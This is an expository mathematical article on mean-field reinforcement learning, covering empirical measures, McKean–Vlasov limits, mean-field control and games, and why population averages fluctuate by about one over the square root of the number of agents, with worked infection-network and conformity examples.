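# Mean-field limits for large populations of learning agents, and the one-over-root-N fluctuations behind them

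## Many learning agents and the distribution that summarises them

Mean-field reinforcement learning studies very large populations of similar agents that act, and often learn, in a shared environment. The theory tracks the share of the population in each possible state rather than each individual agent. The idea comes from the physics of large systems of identical particles. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) lists uses that now include robot swarms, traffic, electricity grids, epidemics, financial markets and defence against botnets. Part of the simplification is exact, and the rest is an approximation whose error is usually about one over the square root of the number of agents.

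### One agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its decisions by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in a state, which describes its present situation, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state, usually with some randomness, and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a set of odds over actions, for each state. The designer sets the reward but leaves the behaviour open, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes as specifying what the agent should want instead of how to get it. Learning then means finding a good policy from noisy experience because, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) stresses, the agent has no accurate description of the environment to calculate with.

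The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1, and H is the horizon, the number of steps in the sum, which may be infinite. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 2.71 when γ = 0.9 and H = 3, and exactly 10 when H is infinite. If no reward is larger than R, the return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), so a discount factor below 1 keeps the return finite even when H is infinite. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a chance 1 − γ at every step of moving permanently into a state without rewards. With γ = 0.9, it collects ten rewards on average before that happens.

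### N agents

Suppose N agents share the environment. Carmona and Laurière's running example is a network of N computers. Each computer is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible, which gives four states, and it chooses whether to request a change of protection. Defence and infection both reduce its reward. Its probabilities of moving between states depend on the states of all the other computers, so the network can't be treated as N separate problems.

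Each agent still has its own return, but that return now depends on every agent's policy. If one planner chooses for the whole population, the natural objective is the average of the N returns. If the agents are self-interested, each pursues its own return, and the outcome to look for is some kind of equilibrium. When all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are part of it.

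Written out in full, the problem soon becomes unmanageable. A configuration is the complete list of who is in which state. Two states per agent make 2^N configurations, about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred agents; with the four states of the computer example the figure is about 1.6 × 10^60. Joint actions multiply in the same way. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, worked out the consequence for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return to expect from each pair of state and action. A planner who runs it on the joint problem has to try every joint pair, so the number of samples behind the algorithm's guarantee grows exponentially in N. With two states and two actions per agent there are already a trillion pairs at N = 20. (This is a fact about the unstructured problem. Where agents interact only with a few neighbours, Carmona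 and Laurière point out, other methods can exploit that.)

Often, though, only the number of agents in each state matters. With two states, the share of agents in state 1 can take only N + 1 values: 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models*, Bäuerle and Höfer (2023) compare this number with 2^N to show how much a symmetric problem shrinks. A hundred two-state agents have 101 possible head-counts. A hundred of the four-state computers have 176,851, which is large but still easy for a machine to handle.

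Very small groups gain nothing from planning over distributions instead of configurations. The algorithm in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) therefore plans over configurations as long as |S|^k is no larger than |S|·k^|S|, where |S| is the number of states and k the number of agents, and over distributions after that. With two states, it switches at seven agents.

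### Two premises

A head-count can replace the configuration only under two premises. The first is that the agents are exchangeable: one can relabel them in any way without changing any probability. Modellers usually secure this by giving all agents the same states, actions, transition rule and reward function, and by letting each draw its individual noise independently from the same source. The other premise is that each agent feels the rest only through their distribution. Agent i then moves by a rule of the form

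next state of i = F(state of i, action of i, distribution of the population, individual noise, common noise),

with the same F for everyone. Common noise is any shock that hits all agents at once, such as a surge in attacks on the computer network. In Carmona and Laurière's general version the distribution covers states and actions together, so that agents can respond to what others do as well as to where they are.

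The two premises overlap. If a rule treats all the other agents alike, then for any fixed N it can depend only on how many of them are in each state. The second premise adds that F stays the same as N grows. A single agent has weight 1/N in the distribution, so in a large population each agent has little effect on any other, provided that small changes in the distribution do not cause large changes in the value of F.

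The reduction can fail even for four agents on a ring. Suppose each agent picks option 1 next time exactly when both of its neighbours picked it this time, and two agents are at option 1 now. If they sit side by side, nobody picks it next. If they sit opposite each other, two agents do. The share at option 1 is one half in both cases, so it does not determine what happens next. Populations on networks therefore need other tools. A population with a few distinct types needs one distribution per type, and *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) uses this construction.

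### The empirical measure

Divide the head-count by N and the result is the empirical measure, μ^N. It gives each agent's current state weight 1/N:

μ^N(s) = (number of agents in state s) / N.

Bäuerle (2021), in *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with five individuals who move between the corners of a triangle. If they stand at corners 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3, the empirical measure, which records the fraction of individuals at each corner, is μ^N = (2/5, 1/5, 2/5). Relabelling the individuals doesn't change this vector. Thirty configurations share it, and the 243 possible configurations give only 21 empirical measures.

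The rewards can also be calculated without knowing which agent is where. In Bäuerle's example, each individual earns 1 for standing at corner 1, and everybody loses 1 if the average position is within one half of that corner. Under μ^N the average position is 2, so nobody loses anything and the mean reward is 2/5, the fraction of agents at corner 1. Similarly, a planner decides what fraction of the agents at each corner should go where, instead of giving each agent its own order.

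μ^N is also enough to predict the future, though this is less obvious. Suppose two configurations have the same empirical measure, and agents in the same state follow the same policy. One configuration is then a relabelling of the other. We can relabel the individual noise to match without changing any probabilities, because the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution. Each agent in the second configuration then moves exactly as its counterpart in the first does, so the two new configurations also have the same empirical measure. The next μ^N therefore depends only on the current μ^N, the policy and fresh noise. *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality* (2022) makes this argument for the joint distribution of states and actions. *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) states the result as a theorem: for any given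 sequence of actions, the empirical measure is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends on the past only through its present value.

Bäuerle extended the result from prediction to optimisation. Suppose one planner knows which agent is in which state, another sees only μ^N, and both face the same noise. Any decision by either planner has a matching decision by the other that earns the same reward and leads to the same next μ^N. Applying this at each step shows that the best achievable return is the same in both problems, so the planner gains nothing from knowing which agent is which.

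All of this holds exactly for any number of agents. But μ^N is still random, and with more than a few states it can take too many values to work with easily. For example, a thousand agents with ten states each have about 3 × 10^21 possible empirical measures. The randomness and the number of possible values are the reasons for taking the limit as N grows.

A small model, the conformity example, has just enough feedback to show what happens there. Each agent independently picks option 1 with probability

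1/2 + a(x − 1/2),

where x is the share that picked it last time and a is a fixed number between −1 and 1. When a is positive, agents lean towards the majority; when it is negative, they lean away from it. Suppose that a = 0.5 and that three out of five agents picked option 1 last time. Each agent now picks it with probability 0.55, whoever the three were, and the next head-count is the number of heads in five tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

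### Measuring error and distance

To compare a random share with a fixed prediction one needs a measure of error. The variance of a random number X is its average squared distance from its own mean, E[(X − E[X])²], where E stands for the expected value. The root-mean-square error, or RMS error, is about the distance from a prediction m instead: it is the square root of E[(X − m)²]. A short identity connects them,

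E[(X − m)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − m)²,

so the squared error is the sum of a part due to scatter and a part due to aiming at the wrong point. Take two agents in the conformity example with a = 0, which means that each tosses a fair coin. The share at option 1 is 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its mean is 1/2 and its variance 1/8, and the prediction 1/2 has an RMS error of about 0.35. A worse prediction, 0.6, adds only 0.01 to the squared error and brings the RMS error to about 0.37. With so few agents, scatter swamps the mistake.

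Gu and colleagues compare whole distributions using the ℓ1 distance, ‖μ − ν‖₁, which is the sum of |μ(s) − ν(s)| over all states s. With two states, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 apart, twice the difference in either state's share. The distance is at most 2, which it reaches when the distributions have no state in common. When one agent changes state, μ^N moves by 2/N.

The Lipschitz constant L of a rule f that turns distributions into distributions is the largest factor by which the rule can stretch the distance between two of them. Formally, it is the smallest number for which

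‖f(μ) − f(ν)‖₁ ≤ L ‖μ − ν‖₁

holds for every pair μ and ν. In the conformity example with a = 0.5, the distributions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) lead to choice probabilities of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.5). A distance of 0.2 has shrunk to 0.1. Every other pair gives the same factor, so L = |a|.

Gu and colleagues assume finite Lipschitz constants for both the rewards and the transition probabilities. For convergence itself, Bäuerle and Höfer need only continuity and a limit with one possible path, but they too need the Lipschitz conditions to show that the error shrinks like 1/√N over a finite horizon. They also give a two-state example without such a constant, in which a small change in the starting distribution has a large effect. Agents can move from state 2 to state 1 but not back, and they move at a rate that makes the share y in state 1 grow at speed y^(1/3). The cube root is infinitely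 steep at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant there. If all N agents start in state 2, they stay there for ever. If one starts in state 1 instead, the starting distribution changes by only 2/N, but for large N the share follows the curve (2t/3)^(3/2), where t is time, and is past one half by t = 1.

If L is finite, a small error in μ^N causes at most a proportional error at the next step, so it is sensible to replace the random distribution with a fixed one. This raises three questions: which distribution μ^N approaches as N grows, and what rule governs how that distribution changes over time; how far a population of N agents typically strays from it; and in what sense a random μ^N can converge to it.

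## The infinite-population model

As N grows, μ^N approaches the probability distribution of a single typical agent. The construction starts from the rule by which each of the N agents moves. In symbols,

X^i_{t+1} = F(X^i_t, α^i_t, μ^N_t, ε^i_{t+1}, ε⁰_{t+1}),

where X^i_t is the state of agent i at time t, α^i_t is its action, ε^i_{t+1} is its individual noise and ε⁰_{t+1} is the common noise.

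### From N agents to one

We first ignore the common noise and suppose that the agents draw their starting states independently from a distribution μ_0 and all follow the same policy π. By the law of large numbers, the share of agents in each state is close to μ_0 when N is large. If we replace μ^N_0 with μ_0 in the rule, each agent's next state depends only on its own state, action and noise, so the agents are still independent at time 1 and all have the same distribution, μ_1. The shares at time 1 should then be close to μ_1, and we can repeat the argument for time 2.

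Since all agents now move by the same law, one equation describes them:

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, α_t, μ_t, ε_{t+1}), where μ_t is the law of X_t.

This equation is the McKean–Vlasov limit of the N-agent system, and X_t is the state of the representative agent. The law of X_t, meaning its probability distribution, is μ_t. For each state, μ_t gives both the probability that the representative agent is in that state and the share of the infinite population in it. The definition is not circular, even though X moves according to its own law, because each step needs only the law at time t, which the previous step has supplied.

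Every replacement of μ^N_t by μ_t introduces a small error, and a proof has to show that these errors do not build up. Carmona and Laurière state convergence for a fixed policy and a fixed time. They drive the finite system and the limit with the same noise. If F is continuous in the state and the distribution, then as N grows, each agent's state converges with probability one to that of its counterpart in the limit, and μ^N_t converges to μ_t. Continuity alone does not give a rate of convergence.

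To follow the distribution without following any agent, average the rule over states, actions and noise. Write P(y | x, α, μ) for the probability of moving from state x to state y after action α when the population has distribution μ. Then

Γ(μ, π)(y) = Σ_x μ(x) Σ_α π(α | x, μ) P(y | x, α, μ),

and the distribution moves by μ_{t+1} = Γ(μ_t, π). Γ is the population map. Once μ_0 and π are fixed, the whole sequence μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, … is fixed too, although the representative agent still moves at random. In Carmona and Laurière's computer network, the policy consists of four numbers, the probabilities of requesting a change of protection in each of the four states, and Γ turns four shares into four new shares.

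A stripped-down network with invented numbers shows the map at work. Ignore protection, and let y be the share of infected computers. A susceptible computer catches the infection with probability 0.4y, and an infected one recovers with probability 0.2. The population map is then

y_{t+1} = 0.8y_t + 0.4y_t(1 − y_t).

If 20% of the computers are infected now, 22.4% are infected after one step and 24.9% after two. From any positive starting share, the sequence approaches 50%, where new infections and recoveries balance.

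### Why mathematicians call the process nonlinear

In an ordinary Markov chain the transition probabilities do not depend on the distribution, so one can split a population into parts, run each part separately and add up the results. This fails in the infection model. Take two equally large networks with 10% and 30% of their computers infected. If they stay apart, the infected shares after one step are 11.6% and 32.4%, which average 22%. If they merge first, the joint network starts with 20% infected and has 22.4% infected after one step, because infected computers in one half can now reach susceptible computers in the other.

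A process is nonlinear in this sense when its transition law depends on its own current distribution. Henry McKean introduced such processes in 1966, for particles that diffuse in continuous time. The other half of the name McKean–Vlasov comes from Anatoly Vlasov, whose equation describes the charged particles of a plasma. McKean's equation, which Funaki, in *A Certain Class of Diffusion Processes Associated with Nonlinear Parabolic Equations*, writes out for any number of dimensions, reads in one dimension

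∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²/∂x² [σ²(x, u) u] − ∂/∂x [b(x, u) u].

Here u is the density of particles at time t, b is the average speed at which a particle at x drifts, and σ² measures the strength of its random motion. Both b and σ² depend on the entire density u, just as P depends on μ. If they depended on x alone, this would be the ordinary linear equation for a diffusing particle.

An ordinary Markov process can be specified by what happens from each starting point, since any other starting distribution is a mixture of these. Because this splitting fails in the infinite-population model, a different definition is needed. The one that Röckner credits to McKean in *Nonlinear Markov processes in the sense of McKean* assigns a probability distribution over whole paths to each starting time and starting distribution. In *On nonlinear Markov processes in the sense of McKean*, Rehmeier and Röckner (2022) widened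 the definition to include processes behind several well-known equations of physics, such as Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow.

### Shocks that all agents share

The common shocks ε⁰_1, ε⁰_2, … are independent draws from one distribution, and they are independent of the individual noise. The individual noise averages out at each step because an infinite population contains infinitely many draws of it. The common noise does not average out, because there is only one draw of it per step, however large the population.

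The limit must therefore keep it. The representative agent moves by

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, α_t, μ_t, ε_{t+1}, ε⁰_{t+1}),

but μ_t is now the conditional law of X_t given ε⁰_1, …, ε⁰_t, which means the distribution of X_t for someone who knows the common shocks so far. The population map takes the new shock as a further input, μ_{t+1} = Γ(μ_t, π, ε⁰_{t+1}), and the sequence of distributions is random. The agents are no longer independent of one another, since a bad shock hurts them all, but they are independent once the shocks are known.

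Suppose that attacks in the infection model surge at half of all steps, chosen at random, and that a surge doubles the infection probability from 0.4y to 0.8y. If 20% of the infinite population is infected, the infected share rises to 22.4% at the next step without a surge and to 28.8% with one. The unconditional probability that a given computer is infected at the next step is the average of the two, 25.6%. But no very large network will have an infected share near 25.6% at that step. A forecast based on the unconditional probability is off by 3.2 percentage points with or without a surge, and adding computers doesn't reduce the error.

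Probability theorists have long studied limits that remain random. *Stochastic McKean-Vlasov equations* extends the law of large numbers to exchangeable, strongly dependent diffusing particles. Their empirical measures converge in law to a "measure-valued diffusion", a distribution that evolves randomly over time.

In a decision problem, the planner can be another source of shared randomness. If the planner tosses one coin to decide whether the computers request protection, either all of them request it or none does, whereas half of the infinite population requests it if each computer tosses its own coin. Carmona and Laurière therefore condition μ_t on the planner's coin tosses as well as on the common noise. They keep these tosses in the model partly because a planner who is still learning has to try different policies.

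### The decision problem over distributions

For a planner who controls the infinite population, the state is the distribution μ. Carmona and Laurière call the step from the agent's state to the distribution "lifting". The planner's action is a joint distribution ν of states and actions, where ν(x, α) is the share of the population that is in state x and takes action α. The planner can't directly move agents between states, so for each state x, the shares ν(x, α) must sum to μ(x) over all actions α. Under this constraint, choosing ν amounts to choosing a policy π, because ν(x, α) = μ(x)π(α | x).

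Let r(x, α, ν) be the reward of one agent. The lifted reward is its average over the population,

R(ν) = Σ_{x,α} ν(x, α) r(x, α, ν),

and the best achievable expected return V(μ) satisfies the Bellman equation

V(μ) = max_ν { R(ν) + γ E[V(Γ(μ, ν, ε⁰))] },

where the maximum runs over all ν whose state shares are μ, and Γ now takes ν in place of the policy. (Carmona and Laurière minimise costs, so their equation has a minimum here.) The first term in the braces is the reward at this step. The second is the discounted value of the distribution that the population reaches next. Only the common noise is left inside the expected value. Without it the expectation disappears, and the planner steers a distribution along a path with no randomness at all.

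The equation determines V because it has only one bounded solution. Suppose two candidate functions V and V′ differ by at most d at every distribution. If we insert them on the right-hand side, the contents of the braces differ by at most γd for each ν, and so do the maxima. Each round of this computation therefore multiplies the distance between candidates by at most γ, so two bounded solutions must be equal, and repeated rounds approach the solution from any bounded starting guess. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds.

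Carmona and Laurière prove that this solution is the optimal return. They assume that Γ is continuous for each value of the common shock, that the reward is continuous, and that the state and action sets are compact, as finite sets always are. They also show that some optimal policy is a fixed rule which assigns one ν to each μ. Under this rule, the planner doesn't need to randomise or keep track of time, though individual agents may still randomise their actions according to ν. Using the full history of the noise doesn't improve the optimal return either, because for every policy that does so, they construct one with the same return that uses only the agent's own state, the current distribution and the planner's current random draw.

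The problem no longer depends on N, but V is now a function on a continuum, even if each agent has only a few states. For the four-state computers, the set of distributions is three-dimensional. One of Carmona and Laurière's methods puts a grid on this set and runs Q-learning on it, as if the population were one agent. A grid with steps of 1/100 has 176,851 points, the same as the number of possible head-counts for a hundred computers. But the grid's size depends on the desired accuracy and stays the same for a million computers.

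### Planners and self-interested agents

In the limit, a single agent has weight zero, so its actions alone don't change μ_t, but a planner's policy does because every agent follows it. The infection model illustrates this difference.

In the version without surges, suppose 20% of computers are infected and a patch protects a susceptible computer during the first step only. We count how many of the next two steps each computer spends infected. If the planner patches every susceptible computer, the infected share is 16% after the first step and 18.2% after the second, instead of 22.4% and 24.9%, which saves 0.164 infected steps per patch. An owner who patches one computer alone saves 0.137 infected steps for that computer and changes nothing for the others. Even if everyone else patches, the owner saves only 0.139. So if a patch costs as much as 0.15 infected steps, the planner patches all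 the susceptible computers, while self-interested owners patch none.

The planner's problem is mean-field control, while the owners' problem is a mean-field game. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced mean-field games in the mid-2000s, as did Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines independently. In the game, the representative agent takes the path μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, … as given and chooses the best policy against it. The path and policy form an equilibrium if a population following the policy produces that path. "Nobody patches" is an equilibrium because not patching is the best choice against the path 20%, 22.4%, 24.9%, and this is the path that results if nobody patches.

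### Other uses of "mean field"

Reinforcement learning researchers also use the term for something that involves no infinite population. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the number of agents finite and simplified each agent's Q-function, the estimate of its return for a given state and a given joint action. They first assumed that the Q-function of agent j is an average of pairwise terms,

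Q^j(s, α^1, …, α^N) = (1/n) Σ_k Q^j(s, α^j, α^k),

where k runs over the n neighbours of agent j. They then replaced all the neighbours by one virtual neighbour who takes their mean action.

The justification is a Taylor expansion. Write each action as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for every other. The mean ᾱ of these lists gives the share of neighbours that chose each option, and neighbour k deviates from it by δ^k = α^k − ᾱ. With s and α^j held fixed and dropped from the notation, expanding each pairwise term around ᾱ gives

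(1/n) Σ_k Q(α^k) = Q(ᾱ) + ∇Q(ᾱ) · (1/n) Σ_k δ^k + (1/2n) Σ_k δ^k · ∇²Q(α̃^k) δ^k,

where α̃^k is a point between ᾱ and α^k. The middle term is zero because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. Dropping the last term leaves Q(ᾱ), a function of the agent's own action and one average.

Yang and colleagues show that if the gradient of Q has Lipschitz constant M, each product in the last sum lies between −2M and 2M. The error from dropping the term is therefore at most M, a bound that does not depend on n or N. Products cancel only when their signs differ, so the cancellation that Yang and colleagues expect among similar neighbours can fail. Suppose there are two options and Q(ᾱ) is the square of the share that chose the first. A neighbour who chose the first option contributes 1 to the pairwise average, and any other neighbour contributes 0. If the neighbours split evenly, the pairwise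 average is 1/2 and Q(ᾱ) is 1/4, so the error is 1/4 however many neighbours there are.

One can avoid this error altogether. Each neighbour takes exactly one of the available options, so the pairwise average is already the sum of the options' values weighted by their shares in ᾱ. If Q interpolates linearly between the options, the last term vanishes and the formula is exact. The pairwise form is the real restriction, since it excludes, for example, a reward that appears only when at least three neighbours agree. In practice the algorithm is less restricted than its derivation, because it trains a neural network directly on ᾱ, and the network can learn such a threshold.

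Replacing neighbours by their mean action is thus a modelling choice that may suit a small group as well as a large one. Yang and colleagues' worked example has nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid, with four neighbours each. The algorithm also feeds the observed ᾱ into the Q-function and never replaces it with a deterministic limit, so an error of order 1/√N does not describe what the method neglects.

In the theory of neural networks, the "particles" are neurons. When a network has one hidden layer of N neurons and its output is the average of their contributions, training adjusts each neuron's weights in a way that depends on the other neurons only through that average. The neurons therefore interact much as the agents above do, and with suitable random starting weights and step sizes, the distribution of weights across neurons has a McKean–Vlasov limit as N grows. Here, though, N is the width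 of one network rather than the number of agents, and the network may belong to a single agent that is alone in its environment.

### The conformity example and its limit

In the conformity example, an agent's state is the option it picked last time. Its action is its next pick, which becomes its next state. Every agent follows the same policy and picks option 1 with probability 1/2 + a(x − 1/2), where x = μ(option 1), regardless of its own last pick. For positive a, an agent can do this by copying, with probability a, the last pick of an agent chosen at random from the whole population, and otherwise tossing a fair coin. For negative a, it picks the opposite of the randomly chosen agent's last pick with probability |a|, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The example has no rewards, and the agents don't optimise or learn. Because their policy is fixed, any difference between the finite population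 and the limit comes from their individual draws.

Write m_t for the share at option 1 in the limit. The population map and its solution are

m_{t+1} = 1/2 + a(m_t − 1/2), m_t = 1/2 + a^t(m_0 − 1/2).

If 90% of the agents start at option 1 and a = 0.5, the share at option 1 falls to 70%, 60% and then 55%. If a = −0.5, the share alternates between above and below one half, going from 90% to 30%, 60% and then 45%. Since |a| is less than 1, the share always approaches one half.

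This map is a straight line, so here one can split a population and recombine the results without error. The process is nonlinear all the same, because an agent's probabilities depend on the distribution. Compare it with a population in which agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last pick with probability (1 + a)/2. The next share at option 1 is then

m(1 + a)/2 + (1 − m)(1 − a)/2 = 1/2 + a(m − 1/2),

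which is the same map. The two populations have identical shares at every step, but their members behave differently. With a = 0.5 and an even split, an agent of the second kind repeats its last pick 75% of the time and a conformist only 50% of the time. The sequence m_t alone cannot tell the two apart, which is one reason to define nonlinear processes by the laws of whole paths, as Röckner does.

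A finite population follows m_t only approximately. For the five agents with a = 0.5 and three at option 1, the map predicts a share of 0.55, but the actual share must be a multiple of 0.2.

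## Why the population average fluctuates by about one over root N

If three of five agents picked option 1 last time and a = 0.5, the predicted next share is 0.55, with an RMS error of 0.22. For five hundred agents with the same starting share, the RMS error is 0.022. Both errors come from a short variance calculation that works for any population whose agents draw their next states independently.

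### One time step

Fix the present configuration and the policy, and leave out common noise. Let p_i(s) be the probability that agent i is in state s at the next step, and let B_i equal 1 if the agent arrives there and 0 if it doesn't. The next share of agents in state s is the average of these numbers,

μ^N_{t+1}(s) = (B_1 + B_2 + … + B_N)/N.

Its mean is the average of the p_i(s). Agents in the same state have the same p_i(s), so this average weights each current state by its share of the population. The population map computes the same weighted average, so the mean is exactly Γ(μ^N_t, π)(s). The prediction therefore has no bias, and its expected squared error equals the variance.

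The variance of B_i is p_i(s)(1 − p_i(s)), which is at most 1/4. Since the draws are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so

E[(μ^N_{t+1}(s) − Γ(μ^N_t, π)(s))²] = (1/N²) Σ_i p_i(s)(1 − p_i(s)) ≤ 1/(4N),

where the expected value is for someone who knows the present configuration. The RMS error is at most 1/(2√N).

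In the conformity example with x = 1/2, every agent picks option 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the value of a. The standard deviation of the next share is then exactly 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 for N = 100 and 0.005 for N = 10,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many agents. The standard deviation of the number of agents who pick option 1 instead grows with the population, from 5 for N = 100 to 50 for N = 10,000.

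### Independent given the present

The calculation only requires the agents to be independent given the present configuration. Otherwise they are usually correlated, because they all react to the same random distribution. Suppose 100 conformists with a = 0.5 start from an even split. After one step, their share has a standard deviation of 0.05. At the second step, the choices of any two agents have a covariance of a² × 0.05² = 0.000625, which is a correlation of 0.0025. Through this correlation, part of the first step's error carries over into the second. The correlation has no effect within a step, because the present share determines each agent's odds and the agents then choose independently.

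With common noise, one has to know the common shock as well.

The draws need not be identically distributed either. If 200 of 1,000 computers are infected in the infection model without surges, each infected computer stays infected with probability 0.8, and each susceptible one becomes infected with probability 0.08. The number infected at the next step has mean 160 + 64 = 224 and variance 32 + 58.9 = 90.9, so the infected share has a standard deviation of 0.0095. If all 1,000 computers had the same 22.4% chance of infection, the standard deviation would be 0.0132.

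Unequal probabilities always reduce the scatter in this way, because the average of p_i(s)(1 − p_i(s)) equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the p_i(s) across agents, where p̄ is the average of the p_i(s). In the extreme case every p_i(s) is 0 or 1, and the next share doesn't fluctuate at all. Under independence, the one-step error is therefore at most of order 1/√N, and it reaches that order when a fixed fraction of the agents have probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1.

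A planner can reduce the fluctuation by coordinating the agents' choices instead of leaving them independent. For example, if the planner assigns exactly half of the agents to option 1 instead of letting each toss a coin, the share is exactly 1/2.

### From one state to the whole distribution

Suppose that all agents draw independently from the same distribution μ over a finite set of states. Adding the variances of the shares over all states gives the expected squared Euclidean distance,

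E[Σ_s (μ^N(s) − μ(s))²] = Σ_s μ(s)(1 − μ(s))/N = (1 − Σ_s μ(s)²)/N.

This is an equality when all agents draw from μ. If they draw from different distributions whose average is μ, the right-hand side is an upper bound, because differences between the agents' probabilities reduce the scatter. The numerator is less than 1, so the Euclidean RMS error stays below 1/√N however many states there are. For a uniform distribution over 10 states and N = 1,000, the error is √(0.9/1000) = 0.03.

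The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute errors instead, so many small errors can make it large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √|S| times the Euclidean distance, where |S| is the number of states. In the example, this gives a bound of √10 × 0.03, or about 0.095. The expected ℓ1 distance is about 0.076, so the bound is fairly tight for a uniform distribution. If nearly all the agents are in two of the ten states, the ℓ1 distance is closer to √2 times the Euclidean distance.

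The same factor appears in the error bounds for mean-field reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues obtain it by counting sign choices. The ℓ1 distance between μ^N and μ is the largest signed sum of their differences over all ways of giving each state a sign, +1 or −1. There are 2^|S| ways to choose the signs, and for each one the signed sum is an average of N independent bounded terms with mean zero. The expected maximum of M such averages grows only like √(log M)/√N, and with M = 2^|S|, log M is proportional to |S|. Their bound is √(8 ln 2 · |S|/N), which gives 0.24 in the example with 10 states.

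In *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022) use a sharper inequality that gives √(|S|/N), or 0.1. It follows from the variances alone, because the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most its mean, and an agent's probabilities for all states sum to 1.

Both models also let the transition probabilities depend on the share of agents taking each action. The agents' next states are then independent only given the present states and the actions. The realised action shares differ from those the policy prescribes on average, and the difference affects every agent's transition. With |A| actions, Mondal and colleagues bound the one-step ℓ1 error by (2 + L_P)(√|S| + √|A|)/√N, where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. If the transition probabilities do not depend on the action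 shares, the bound falls to 2√|S|/√N. The factor of 2 arises because the proof bounds the randomness of the actions and of the transitions separately, and it can be avoided by treating each agent's action and transition as a single draw.

Because of the √|S| factor, the ℓ1 distance doesn't shrink as N grows if the number of states grows with it. If N agents are placed uniformly at random over N states, about 37% of the states are empty, and the ℓ1 distance stays near 0.74 however large N is. If the agents have continuous positions with a smooth density μ, the ℓ1 distance between μ^N and μ is always 2.

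### Continuous states and the Wasserstein distance

For continuous states one needs a distance that treats nearby positions as nearly equal. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W₁(μ, ν) = min E|X − Y|,

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a random position X with distribution μ and a random position Y with distribution ν. If all agents stand at 0.50 in one population and at 0.51 in another, the ℓ1 distance is 2 but W₁ is 0.01. As Bobkov and Ledoux (2019), in *A simple Fourier analytic proof of the AKT optimal matching theorem*, recall, W₁ is also the largest difference in averages,

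W₁(μ, ν) = max_u |∫u dμ − ∫u dν|,

over all functions u with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

How fast W₁(μ^N, μ) shrinks now depends on the dimension d of the state space. The table gives the worst-case order for independent draws from a distribution on a bounded set. Its last column uses the explicit constants from Fournier (2022), *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*. These constants are for a cube with sides of length 1, where the distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference.

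| Dimension | Worst-case order of the expected W₁ | Agents needed for ten times the accuracy | Fournier's bound for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) | 100 times as many | 0.024 |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) √(log N) | slightly more than 100 times as many | 0.077 |
| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many | 0.17 |
| 6 | N^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times as many | 0.42 |

In one dimension, the calculation for a single share is enough to bound the expected W₁. W₁ is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of mass at or below each point x. The share of agents at or below x has an RMS error of at most 1/(2√N). On an interval of length 1, the expected area is therefore also at most 1/(2√N), about a fifth of Fournier's bound.

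In dimension d ≥ 3, the gaps between N points limit how small W₁ can be. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) divides a cube into about N small cubes with sides of order N^(−1/d). If the agents are spread uniformly, a fixed fraction of the small cubes contain no agent. Much of the mass that μ puts in an empty cube is at a distance of order N^(−1/d) from the nearest agent, so W₁ cannot be of smaller order than that.

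Fournier and Guillin's upper bound explains all the dimensions together. Cut the unit cube into 2^(dℓ) cubes with sides 2^(−ℓ), for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level ℓ there are 2^(dℓ) "states", so the ℓ1 error in their shares is at most √(2^(dℓ)/N). Correcting this error means moving mass over a distance of order 2^(−ℓ). The cost at level ℓ is therefore of order

2^(−ℓ) × √(2^(dℓ)/N) = 2^((d/2 − 1)ℓ)/√N.

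In dimension one, halving the cubes' side length multiplies the average distance the mass moves at each level by 0.71, so the coarsest levels dominate and the total is of order 1/√N. In dimension three, each halving multiplies it by 1.41, so the finest level dominates. One can stop when there are about as many cubes as agents, and the average distance at that level is of order N^(−1/3). *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) describes the same construction as a recursive search for an efficient way to move the mass. According to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017), Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády used the idea in 1984 for points in a square.

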